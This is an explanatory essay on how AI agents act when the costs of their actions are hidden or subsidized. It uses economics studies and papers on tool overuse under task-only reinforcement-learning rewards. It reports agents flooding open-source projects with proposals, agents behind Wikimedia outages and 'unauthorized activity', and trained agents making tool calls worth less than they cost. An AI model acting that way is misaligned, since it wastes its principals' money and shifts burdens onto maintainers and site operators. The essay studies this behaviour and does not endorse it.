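# How AI Agents Behave When the Costs of Acting Are Hidden or Subsidized

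## What an action costs, and when the agent does not see it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until it decides to stop. An action is anything the agent does that uses resources or changes something outside it, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Every action costs somebody something, but much training and testing scores an agent only on whether the task succeeded, so an agent that succeeds after forty searches gets the same score as one that succeeds after four. Whether agents developed this way act more than they should is a fairly new question, and answering it requires knowing what the costs are, who bears them, and when an action is worth its cost.

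### The loop and the training

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's loop in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*. The agent starts from a text that holds its instructions and the user's request. It writes some reasoning, then either makes a tool call, naming an outside program or service and supplying the inputs, or gives a final answer and stops. After a tool call, the software around the model adds the reasoning, the call and the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and starts another round. A coding agent spends its rounds searching through files, editing them, running tests and reading error messages.

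The growing text raises the bill because providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the token bills of coding agents, explains that consumption grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text each call replays. Suppose a job starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The model then reads 140,000 tokens over ten steps and 480,000 over twenty, so doubling the steps more than triples the reading. A long file opened early is billed again at every later step. Caching, where the provider stores text that the model has already processed, makes rereading cheaper but does not reduce the number of tokens.

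Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program gives each rollout a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. For code, the reward often comes from running tests on the finished change. A task-only reward depends on success and ignores the resources used, so two rollouts that pass the same tests get the same reward even if one opened the same file nine times.

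### One job and who pays for it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source library. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a worked example for the token part of the bill. A one-hour session with the model Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, which includes $0.20 for reading 50,000 tokens at $4 per million, $0.30 for writing 15,000 tokens at $20 per million, and $0.08 for running time. *Pricing* also lists web searches at $10 per thousand, or one cent each. Most of the other figures in the table are illustrative.

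| Cost | What the job uses up | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and running time | $0.58 (Anthropic's example) | Whoever holds the account |
| Paid services | 20 searches at a cent each, $0.20 (the number of searches is illustrative) | Whoever holds the account |
| Waiting time | 40 minutes (illustrative) | The developer, and anyone queuing for the same test machines |
| Reviewers' attention | Half an hour at $80 an hour, $40 (illustrative) | The library's maintainers, often volunteers |
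| Load on outside sites | 300 page requests (illustrative) | The sites' operators and whoever funds them |
| Changes that are hard to undo | A deleted database, a message to the wrong person; no standard price | The owner of the data, or the person who got the message |

The two billed items total 78 cents. The reviewer's half hour, which nobody bills for, is worth about fifty times as much.

Anthropic's session is admittedly small. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults, and two of the models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same faults. Reading 1.5 million tokens would cost $6 at the Opus price, or 30 cents if every token came from the cache. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, reports an average cost of around $13 per developer per working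 day across its business customers. These costs are real, but a company can see them and decide whether they are worth paying.

The costs further down the table are harder for the agent to see. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes what happened to DataFusion, an open-source database engine that Andrew Lamb helps maintain, when agents made it easy to propose changes. The number of open proposals rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. The project ran its automatic tests on shared machines whose capacity had once seemed unlimited, and on some autumn days a test waited more than seven hours to start. The maintainers then moved the tests onto the contributors' own accounts, which cut the wait to minutes and shifted that cost back to the people causing it. The project still bears the cost of reviewers' time.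 It now limits outside contributors to three open proposals at once, but the total is still climbing.

Reviewers elsewhere describe a similar imbalance. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they objected to changes that came with no stated reason, no evidence of checking and nobody to answer for them, because the reviewer then had to do that work. They did not reject changes simply because AI had written them. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Review of people's proposals got faster, but the number of proposals rose sharply, the rise in those from bots lasted, and the bots' proposals took longer to review and merge. Tunc concludes that the maintainers' burden grew.

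Agents also put load on outside sites. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, linked agents from OpenAI to an outage, as Holt (2026) reported in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the agents sent millions of automated requests, which Wikimedia thinks may have contributed to a failure in May when half of outside queries to one of its services timed out. Donors pay for Wikimedia's servers. In a joint statement quoted in LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, organisations that host software packages for programmers to download also blame generative and agentic AI for a surge of "often wasteful automated usage". According to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, they now want their commercial users to become paying customers.

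The last row of the table depends a good deal on the tools. Claude Code can restore a project's code to an earlier checkpoint, so a bad edit there may take a minute to undo, but a message can't be taken back once it is sent.

### How a cost drops out of the decision

Here, the cost of an action means what it uses up or damages, whoever bears it, and the price means the part of that cost that falls on whoever decides, in money or in reward. A cost can fail to influence a decision in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

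The cost of an action may be hidden from the agent. Nothing in the agent's text shows what a call costs, and the agent estimates it poorly. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting a task, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to guess too low. Costs can be hidden from people too. On Anthropic's team plans, for instance, the spending report shows no dollar figure for work within a member's allowance.

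An action can also be subsidized, meaning that someone other than the decider bears part or all of its cost, as the maintainers of DataFusion did with the test machines. Telling the decider about the cost does not solve this by itself, because a contributor may know that the reviewers are overloaded and still have no reason of their own to hold back.

In the remaining case, the agent knows about a cost, but its score leaves that cost out. The instructions can give the price of a search in dollars while the reward counts only finished tasks, so training gives the agent no reason to use the price. Tests have the same gap. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *To Call or Not to Call* that most evaluations of tool use report how well whole tasks turned out, which obscures whether any particular call was warranted. The fix is to include spending in the score, for example with a reward that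 drops to zero when the agent goes over budget.

A single search can have all three problems at once. During training, the agent often sees no price, the developer pays for the search, and the reward does not account for the cost. Adding a price list to the instructions would fix only the first problem.

### When an action is worth making

A single action is worth taking when its expected gain exceeds its cost. If success is worth *V*, and an action costing *c* raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, this condition is (*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

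Suppose a task is worth $10 and the agent can make up to four searches before answering. All the figures are illustrative.

| Searches made | Chance of success | Gain from the latest search | Value left at $0.25 a search | Value left at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | $1.20 | $7.95 | $8.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | $0.60 | $8.30 | $8.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | $0.20 | $8.25 | $9.00 |
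| 4 | 0.91 | $0.10 | $8.10 | $9.10 |

If each search costs 25 cents, only the first two are worth making, since the third brings in just 20 cents. If searches are free, all four are worth making. Looking only at the total can be misleading. At 25 cents each, four searches add $2.10 and cost $1.00, but the first two bring in nearly all of the $2.10 and the last two lose 20 cents.

Now suppose the 25 cents is the full cost of a search, and the user pays only two cents of it, one for the search and one for the tokens in a typical page of results. At that price, the agent is right to make all four searches, but the price leaves out the other 23 cents, which fall on the outside site and on people waiting. Each job therefore leaves everyone together 20 cents worse off than two searches would have.

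Some actions are useful only because of what they make possible. A search that finds the name of the right document gains nothing by itself, but the next search may then settle the question. The agent has to apply the rule to both searches together, or it will stop too soon. If an action might do lasting damage, its cost also includes the chance of that damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying data worth $5,000 has an expected cost of $5, which is too much to pay for a gain of $1.

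Wu and colleagues make the rule measurable. They have a model answer each question with and without a tool, and take the difference in score as the gain from the call. If the budget limits the number of calls, those calls should go to the questions with the largest gains. This standard applies only in hindsight, because it requires both outcomes. A working agent has to estimate the gain before it calls the tool, and its estimate can be wrong even when it knows the exact cost.

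### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner can never lower its expected utility by taking in free information before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Ramsey (1990) also gives a proof in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note first published decades after his death.

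The proof rests on one inequality. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the value of choosing act *j* when the finding is *k*, weighted by the probability of that finding. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

On the right, the reasoner picks one act to cover every possible finding. On the left, it waits for the finding and picks the best act for that one. It can still pick the act it would have chosen without waiting, so waiting cannot make it worse off on average, though it may do worse in a particular case.

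The theorem assumes that the agent weighs new information correctly against what it already believes. Suppose an agent has one chance to repair a fault, and success is worth $10. It puts the probability that the fault is in module A at 0.6 and in module B at 0.4, so repairing A has an expected value of $6. If a free log file identifies the right module 80% of the time, following it raises the expected value to $8. If the log is right only 55% of the time, A is still more likely even when the log points to B (the joint probabilities are 0.27 for A and 0.22 for B). An ideal reasoner therefore repairs A anyway, and its expected value stays at $6. A model that always follows the log lowers its expected value to $5.50.

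Good's theorem does not apply to that model. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that the proof assumes the reasoner will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. A model that takes signals at face value does neither reliably. Real models can make this mistake, and Wu and colleagues found cases where tool results made answers worse.

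"Free" also rules out costs of time and opportunity as well as money, as Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now*, so a search with no fee is not free if the user is waiting for it. Wheeler goes further and holds that every supposed exception to the principle conceals a cost of learning. That account fits the reader who looks up the villain before choosing a crime novel and so spoils the book. It fits less well with Ahmed and Salow's own case, a clock with sixty unmarked positions. A glance narrows the hand to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. If the true position is odd, the other two are even, and vice versa, so anyone who bets on odd or even after a glance will back the wrong one. Ahmed and Salow concede that their description of what a glance teaches is open to dispute, but if it is right, even a flawless reasoner does better not to look before betting.

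### Cheap action and the action-heavy habit

So when searches cost nothing, an agent that makes all four is doing what a good reasoner would do. Acting often is sensible when actions cost little. An agent has an action-heavy habit if it takes actions whose expected gain is below their cost, and keeps doing so even when the cost is stated in the instructions or deducted from the reward.

Suppose two agents each make four searches when searching is free. Someone then tells both that each search costs $0.25, deducted from the value of the job. One agent drops to two searches, while the other still makes four. An agent's price response is the change in its rate of acting when the stated price changes. These two agents have different price responses, but their behaviour did not show the difference until they were told the price.

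When actions are free to an agent, we can learn very little from counting them about how it would act if it had to pay. Bai and colleagues found that agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often in expensive runs, and that in several of the costlier models about half of all file actions were repeats. The extra spending brought little or no extra accuracy, so it was a waste for whoever paid for the tokens. But the agents were not charged for repeating an action, and they might have been more careful if they had been.

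Observing an agent at a single price may also not show why it searches too much. An agent may believe that the third search will bring in 50 cents when it will really bring in 20. It will run that search at a price of 25 cents but not at 60, whereas an agent that ignores prices will run it at both. At 25 cents the two agents look equally wasteful, although the first needs better estimates of what a search will gain and the second needs a reason to care what a search costs.

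## What people do when a price is removed and when it returns

We can see how an agent or a person responds to a price only when the price changes. Economists have studied such changes in people for decades. They have halved taxi fares, studied flats where the landlord began charging for electricity that used to be included in the rent, and given some families free medical care while charging others. People nearly always used more when someone else paid. The more useful findings are about what people added or gave up, and how much of the change lasted after the price changed again.

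### Half-price rides in Cairo

In *The Demand for Mobility* (working paper, 2023; revised September 2025), Christensen, Nino and Osman randomly assigned 1,373 Uber riders in Cairo to pay the full fare, three quarters of it or half of it for twelve weeks. The app showed the reduced fare whenever a rider looked up a trip. The researchers used Uber's records to measure how far each person travelled by Uber. To measure all travel, they had riders turn on Google Maps location history and read out the totals over the phone.

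| Weekly average | Full fare | 25% off | 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on Uber | 13.6 km | 37 km | 74 km |
| Trips on Uber | 1.5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Travel of every kind | 205 km | 227 km | 306 km |
| Distance on Uber in the 12 weeks after the discounts ended | 12.1 km | 21 km | 22 km |

(For distances, the figures in the discount columns add the estimated effect to the full-fare average.)

At half price, riders more than quadrupled the distance they travelled on Uber. The number of trips, which rose about three and a half times, is probably the more reliable measure. The distance estimate uses a transformation, similar to a logarithm, that can give misleading results when many values are zero, and about 36% of the distance records were zero. Christensen and colleagues tried other scales and concluded that their estimate was, if anything, slightly conservative.

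Some of the increase came from riders switching from other services. Riders with half-price fares took 3.7 more Uber trips a week than the control group but only 2.3 more ride-hailing trips in total, so more than a third of the new Uber trips seem to have replaced rides with a competitor, Careem. They also took about 1.5 fewer bus trips. Their total travel still rose by 49%. Among riders with 25% off, total travel rose by about 10%, which could have been chance.

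Use in the 25% group levelled off after the first week, but the 50% group kept increasing its use for three to five weeks, so a one-week trial would have missed much of the effect. Two further one-week experiments varied whether riders knew about the discount in advance. This made no clear difference, which suggests that riders were not rushing to use the discount before it ended.

The extra trips weren't necessarily wasteful. A person who travels more when travel gets cheaper is behaving sensibly, as is the agent that makes all four searches when searching is free. Women in the sample travelled much less than men to begin with, and many thought the buses unsafe. They responded more strongly to the discount than men did, and those with half-price fares rated their recent journeys as safer.

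Other people in Cairo bear part of the cost of those trips, and Christensen and colleagues used a model to estimate how large that cost would be if the whole city had cheaper rides. They assumed that new technology halved the price of ride-hailing and that the share of people using it rose from 20% to 30%. Congestion would then rise by about 20%. Using a World Bank estimate of what congestion already costs Cairo in delays, fuel, emissions and accidents, they put the added external cost at 0.7% of the city's GDP, compared with benefits to riders worth 6.1%. On those figures cheaper rides are well worth having, even though the gains go mainly to people with above-average incomes and everybody shares the congestion. But the calculation assumes that a ride costs half as much to provide. If a subsidy halved the price instead, somebody would still have to pay the other half, and that amount would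 have to be subtracted from the 6.1%.

About 2% of the riders whom Uber texted signed up, and the sample was younger, richer and better educated than Cairo as a whole, so the percentages may not hold for other people.

### After the discounts ended

Fares then went back to normal, and Uber's records covered another twelve weeks. In those weeks, riders who had received a 25% discount still travelled 73% further on Uber than the control group, which was about two fifths of their increase during the discount. Riders who had received a 50% discount travelled 82% further, a bit less than a fifth of their earlier increase.

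Christensen and colleagues suggest that riders may have learned to make better use of Uber, and that those used to half-price rides may have found the normal fare expensive. The second idea would explain why the larger discount had so little extra effect once it ended. Both ideas are guesses, and the difference between the two groups after the discounts ended was not statistically significant.

Behaviour that persists after a subsidy ends is weak evidence of waste unless somebody also measures what the action is worth. One rider may have discovered during a discount that Uber gets her safely to a hospital she used to avoid, while another opens the app out of habit when the bus would do. Uber's records show the same trip for both, although only the first rider is better off taking it at full fare.

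### When tenants start paying for their own electricity

A Swedish housing company made the opposite change in 2011. It installed meters in roughly 800 flats where the rent had included unlimited electricity, and began charging each household the market price for its own use. *Consequences of a Price Incentive on Free Riding and Electric Energy Consumption* (Elinder, Escobar and Petré, 2017) compared these households with tenants in about 1,000 of the company's other flats, who had paid for their own electricity all along.

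Electricity use fell by about 25%. According to Uppsala University's *One in five residents overuses electricity at neighbours’ expense*, that figure includes stairwells, laundry rooms and outdoor lights, which no single tenant controls. Use inside the flats fell by 36%. It started falling as soon as tenants learned that they would have to pay, and it showed no sign of rising again over the next three years. Nobody assigned the flats at random, so the evidence is a little weaker than the evidence from Cairo, but daily records from 2007 to 2015 make it unlikely that another difference between the two areas explains such a sharp fall.

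Most tenants had not been taking much advantage of the free electricity. As much as two thirds of the saving came from a fifth of them, who had used far more than their neighbours when it was free and about the same amount once they had to pay. In Cairo, the increase was spread fairly evenly across riders. The average effect of a subsidy can therefore be the same whether it changes most people's behaviour somewhat or a few people's enormously.

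Sharing a bill reduces what each household pays for using more, but not to zero. If twenty households split a heating bill equally, one that turns up its radiators pays only a twentieth of the extra cost. *The Tragedy of the Common Heating Bill* (Mayr and Souza, 2025) found that separate heat meters lowered Swiss households' heating expenses by 17% on average, though the effect varied widely between households.

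Elinder and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on the meters prevented two dollars' worth of air pollution, but the landlord who buys them does not collect that benefit. Uppsala University notes that the investment does not always pay off for the landlord, which may justify a public subsidy.

### Knowing the price and knowing the quantity

The Swedish tenants got a bill, but an electricity bill doesn't show which appliances used the most power. *Knowledge is (Less) Power* (Jessoe and Rapson, 2013) tested how much that missing information matters. In the summer of 2011, the study randomly assigned 437 Connecticut households to three groups. 207 were the control group, 130 faced occasional steep price rises lasting two or four hours, and 100 faced the same rises but also received a display that showed their home's electricity use in real time.

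In three of these six events, the price went up by 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 250%, and households heard about it the day before. In the other three, it went up by $1.25 and they had thirty minutes' notice. Each household started with $100 in a special account. The researchers deducted the extra charges from it, and the household kept whatever was left at the end.

With a day's notice, households that only knew the price cut their use by 7%, while those assigned a display cut theirs by 17%. With half an hour's notice, the price-only households did not cut back, and those assigned a display cut their use by 8%, though the 8% could be due to chance. The price was much higher with half an hour's notice, but the response was smaller, presumably because people at work can't turn off an air conditioner at home in thirty minutes.

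Both groups received emails, texts or phone calls about the price. Even among households that confirmed receiving the message, those with displays responded more. Jessoe and Rapson conclude that the display taught people which appliances use the most power. A household that has seen the number on the display jump when the air conditioner comes on knows what to switch off. Households that looked at the display most often also responded most, although people who are keen to save may look more often. Another weakness is that 28 of the 100 households never completed the display part of the experiment, often because they did not arrange an installation visit. The figures above include those households, so dropouts did not create the difference between the groups.

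By the end of August, the price rises had also led both groups to use less electricity in the afternoons and evenings of days when the price was normal. Between seven and eight in the evening, use had fallen since the start of July by 24% in the group without a display and 21% in the group with one. Jessoe and Rapson call this habit formation. It resembles the Uber result in reverse, because households continued to use somewhat less after a temporary price rise. But the Cairo evidence is a better test of what happens after a price change ends, because the riders there knew that their discount was over, while these households knew that another price rise might come at any time.

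### Which uses people give up

Most people can tell that a light left on in an empty room wastes electricity and a working fridge doesn't, but it is much harder to judge whether a chest pain needs a doctor. Between 1971 and 1982, the American research organisation RAND ran an experiment on what happens when people have to pay for medical care. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises the results.

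RAND recruited 2,750 families and randomly assigned them to insurance plans for three to five years. One plan made all care free. Others charged the family 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill, up to a yearly limit that depended on income and never exceeded $1,000. People who paid 25% spent 20% less than those with free care, and people who paid 95% spent about 30% less. They saved by using less care rather than by finding cheaper care.

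RAND's analysts also sorted medical conditions by how well treatment works. The table shows the share of adults who sought care at least once in a year, with the proportional fall in the last column.

| How well treatment works | Free care | With charges | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective, acute conditions | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Highly effective, acute or chronic | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Highly effective, chronic conditions | 13% | 11% | 15% |
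| Quite effective | 23% | 18% | 22% |
| Less effective | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| Rarely effective | 11% | 7% | 36% |
| Rarely effective, and self-care works as well | 39% | 29% | 26% |

Charges led people to cut useful visits as well as useless ones. The falls tend to be only slightly larger towards the bottom of the table, where care is least useful. People with acute conditions that doctors treat very well cut back by nearly a third, more than people with conditions they could have looked after themselves. The pattern was the same in hospitals, where 23% of admissions were inappropriate whether or not the patient paid.

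For most people, the lost care did no measurable harm. But the poorest and sickest 6% of participants did better with free care on four of the thirty conditions that RAND measured. Free care lowered blood pressure among poor patients with hypertension enough to reduce their expected mortality by about 10%.

Charges mostly affected whether people went to the doctor. Once they had gone, charges had only a modest effect on the cost of treatment. A likely reason is that the doctor, who doesn't pay for the tests and follow-up visits, decides on them.

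In *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013) re-examine the experiment's results. They consider whether families on different plans differed in their willingness to take part or in how fully they reported their care, either of which could distort the comparison. They also question the experiment's most famous result, an elasticity of −0.2, which means that a 10% rise in the price to the patient lowers spending by about 2%. A single number can't easily describe how families responded to price, because the price changed during the year. A family that reached its yearly limit paid nothing more.

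More recent evidence on prescription drugs shows more serious harm. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, in effect gives 65-year-olds a drug budget that depends on their month of birth, and they pay much more for drugs once they have spent it. In *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024) found that people with smaller budgets took fewer drugs and died more often. Each $100 reduction in the monthly budget raised mortality by 13.9%. In an earlier version, Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021) reported that the patients most likely to have a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs that would have protected them. Only a third of the 65-year-olds they surveyed thought that going without their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

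Other studies since RAND have had more mixed results. *What do health insurance deductibles do to health care spending growth?* cites some in which patients seemed to distinguish more appropriate care from less appropriate care, and others in which they skipped cancer screening. Much seems to depend on whether patients can judge the benefit of care. Charging for care makes them consider its cost, but a patient who underestimates the benefit of a heart drug may still wrongly forgo it, and a higher price makes that mistake more likely.

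### The repricing of AI coding tools

Programmers who use coding agents have also seen prices change recently. For a while, they usually paid a flat monthly fee. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, included a number of requests in each plan for its coding assistant, Copilot. In *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*, GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and an agent session lasting hours could cost the user the same. GitHub absorbed much of the difference in running costs and called the arrangement "no longer sustainable".

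Some employers went further than making tokens free. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026) reports that companies including Meta ranked staff on leaderboards by how much AI they used. An employee who wants to rank near the top is then rewarded for using more tokens even if the extra use achieves nothing, so the price to that employee is effectively below zero. Developers call the resulting behaviour "tokenmaxxing".

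AI companies began moving from flat pricing to usage-based charges in 2025, when the coding tool Cursor switched most of its customers. By April 2026, OpenAI had moved business customers of its coding agent, Codex, to token prices. PYMNTS's *AI’s Free Ride Is Over and the Tab Is Big* reports that Anthropic's large customers used to pay up to $200 per user a month for a fixed allowance and now pay $20 plus a charge for what they use. On 27 April 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot would also move to usage-based pricing (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). The change took effect on 1 June.

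Copilot's subscription prices stayed the same, but each plan now comes with credits that run down with every token the model reads or writes. A $10 plan includes $10 of credits and a $39 plan includes $39. Users who run out can set a budget for more credits or stop. Simple code completions remain free. Companies can pool their employees' credits. GitHub (2026) announced in *Updates to GitHub Copilot billing and plans* that company administrators can also set a budget for each user.

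For someone who pays for their own plan, this puts a price on starting a long agent session. At a company, it mostly moves the bill from GitHub to the employer. The developer who starts the session still pays nothing, and with pooled credits one heavy user can use up everyone's allowance, much as one tenant can run up a shared heating bill. A budget for each user reduces that problem, but the price a developer faces may then be zero for three weeks and prohibitive in the fourth, much as it is under Medicare's drug budget.

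Users complained quickly. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) described some who had reportedly used up a month's credits in less than a day, and others who shared estimates from GitHub's own tool that their previous month's use would have cost thousands of dollars. Those estimates indicate the size of the old subsidy. Someone on a $39 plan whose use would have cost $2,000 at the new rates was paying about 2% of that price. The estimates do not show how much the same people used in July.

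Reports about companies' bills have the same limitation, because they show changes in price but don't measure changes in use. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, describes a consulting firm that had paid Cursor about $200,000 for a year of 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million to renew at the same level of use, and the firm bargained it down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times higher than the year before. PYMNTS writes that developers used to have no reason to limit their use and now face a cost for each long session. This is plausible, but PYMNTS gives no figures for how much they have cut back.

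If the consulting firm uses Cursor less, it may not be using fewer tokens, because it could be using more through Anthropic. It expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025. Counting only its Cursor sessions would miss that use, just as counting only Careem rides in Cairo would miss trips people take by other means.

A proper measurement would track each developer's token use across all their tools, before and after the change, and compare it with that of developers whose terms stayed the same. GitHub's rollout nearly provides this comparison, because people on annual plans keep the old request-based pricing until their plans expire. But GitHub also charged them more requests for each use of a model, so their price changed too. The tools were also changing. According to LeadDev, internal documents suggested that the cost of serving Copilot's customers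 had nearly doubled between January and April 2026, so a developer could have typed the same prompts in both months and used many more tokens in April.

The response is also hard to quantify. An elasticity divides the percentage change in use by the percentage change in price, which is undefined when the price rises from zero. For a move off a flat plan, the useful figure is the fall in use after charging begins, which Elinder and colleagues report for Swedish electricity.

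### From people to agents

A tenant who gets a large electricity bill remembers it the next time the heater is on. A deployed agent has no such experience, because the bill goes to the account holder and the model's parameters don't change. Its spending on Monday can affect what it does on Tuesday only if someone includes that information in the text it reads, the operator changes its instructions, tools or limits, or the developer retrains it. Studies of people therefore can't establish how an agent will respond to a price, though they are a good source of guesses to test.

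Training is roughly like the discount period in Cairo. An agent that was never charged for searches during training may keep searching at the same rate for a user who has to pay for them, as some riders kept using Uber after the discount ended. The habit could well be stronger in an agent, because the riders paid the full fare themselves, while the user pays for the agent's searches. It could also be weaker, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about prices and thrift, and might search less as soon as its instructions mention what a search costs.

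Stating the price may not be enough. The Connecticut households knew the price of electricity, but they cut back much more when they could also see how much they were using. Agents are in a similar position if they know the price of a token but, as Bai and colleagues found, underestimate how many tokens they will need. A running total of spending might help them more than a price list.

RAND's results suggest two possible problems with charging for an agent's actions. A charge on every action could discourage useful actions as well as wasteful ones, especially if the agent is poor at predicting which searches will help. A charge may also have little effect on the details of the work if the person paying doesn't control them. RAND's patients decided whether to see a doctor but probably had much less say over the treatment. Similarly, a developer who pays by the token may start fewer sessions,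 but the agent still chooses how many files to open in each one.

Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can give the same agent the same task at two prices, without it remembering the first attempt, and repeat the comparison until chance variation averages out. Christensen and colleagues couldn't observe the same rider over the same twelve weeks at both full and half fare, so they had to compare different riders and allow for the differences between them.

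## Why training on success alone can teach an agent to act too much

A reward that depends only on task success can still make a model search more, because of how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model.

### How group-based training treats a tool call

One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average for the group. If a rollout beats the average, the algorithm makes the choices in it more likely, and if it falls short, less likely. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the formula for this comparison, which is called the advantage:

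*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of rollout *i*, *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by *σ* changes the size of the advantages but not their signs, so the example below omits this step.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, four with a tool and four without. Each success receives a reward of 1 and each failure receives 0.

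| | Successes | Average reward | Average advantage | Average reward with a charge of 0.3 for using the tool | Average advantage with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rollouts with the tool | 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 | 0.45 | −0.025 |
| Four rollouts without it | 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.50 | +0.025 |
| All eight | 5 | 0.625 | | 0.475 | |

Training pushes the model towards the tool when there is no charge and slightly away from it when the charge is 0.3. The direction changes at a charge of 0.25, the amount by which the tool raises the chance of success. This is the earlier rule for when an action is worth taking, with a success worth 1 and the cost equal to the amount deducted from the reward. Zeng and colleagues derive the same condition and point out that, without a charge, calling a tool is the best choice even if it raises the chance of being right by only one in ten thousand.

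Now suppose that all eight rollouts succeed. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero, and the algorithm doesn't favor the rollouts that succeeded without the tool. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Zeng and colleagues used, discards such groups. A model that runs a program to add two small numbers can therefore keep doing so however long it is trained. With the 0.3 charge, the rollouts that used the tool would get a reward of 0.7 and the others 1, so the algorithm would favor the rollouts without the tool.

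The algorithm also gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so if one search finds the answer and three find nothing, training makes all four more likely. Failed rollouts make their steps less likely, so a useless search that is equally common in successes and failures gains nothing overall. But an agent that searches a lot is more likely to find the answer, so useless searches tend to be more common in successes, and training reinforces them.

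### What happened to the number of calls

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted tool calls by small models before and after GRPO training. The models could run Python code and search a copy of Wikipedia. For the counts before training, the models were given instructions on how to use the tools.

| Model and type of question | Calls per question, before | Calls per question, after | Score before | Score after |
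|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 0.62 | 1.13 | 37.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge | 1.49 | 2.54 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.96 | 45.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 2.54 | 2.87 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.85 | 1.11 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, knowledge | 2.80 | 3.04 | 28.2 | 48.7 |

(Scores are the percentage correct for mathematics and, for knowledge questions, F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.)

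Tool calls rose in every row, most for the smallest model. Scores also rose, so not every extra call was wasted. About three quarters of the 3B model's increase in calls in mathematics came from two sets of hard competition problems, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and 2025. The untrained model made only one tool call for every five of those problems, which was probably too few.

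More worryingly, training seems to have levelled out the differences in tool use between easy and hard problems. The trained 3B model made 1.13 tool calls per question on grade-school word problems and 1.10 and 1.22 on the two competitions. The untrained model could already answer 72.5% of the word problems without tools.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Chen and colleagues' own method begins with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates about 10,000 worked examples of tool use, and the GRPO models presumably went through it too. The choice of algorithm also matters. With Reinforce++ instead of GRPO, the Llama model's calls on knowledge questions fell from 2.80 to 2.17. Its F1 score matched the one it reached under GRPO with 3.04 calls, but it gave fewer exactly correct answers.

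Zeng and colleagues tested the reward more directly. They trained a 7B model to imitate solutions that use Python, then trained it on mathematics problems with a task-only reward. Its average number of Python calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during this second stage. They also estimated an upper limit on how many calls a correct solution could reasonably need, and the trained models consistently exceeded it. When they trained the model further and deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, the average fell to 2.8. They also enlarged the groups of rollouts at this point, but the penalty is the most likely reason for a change of this size.

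On grade-school problems, the charge cut calls from 2.2 to 0.3 per question while accuracy stayed at 92%, so nearly all of those calls had been unnecessary. On AIME 2025, calls fell from 8.6 to 2.5 and accuracy rose from 23% to 24%. On AIME 2024, calls roughly halved and accuracy fell from 40% to 36%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

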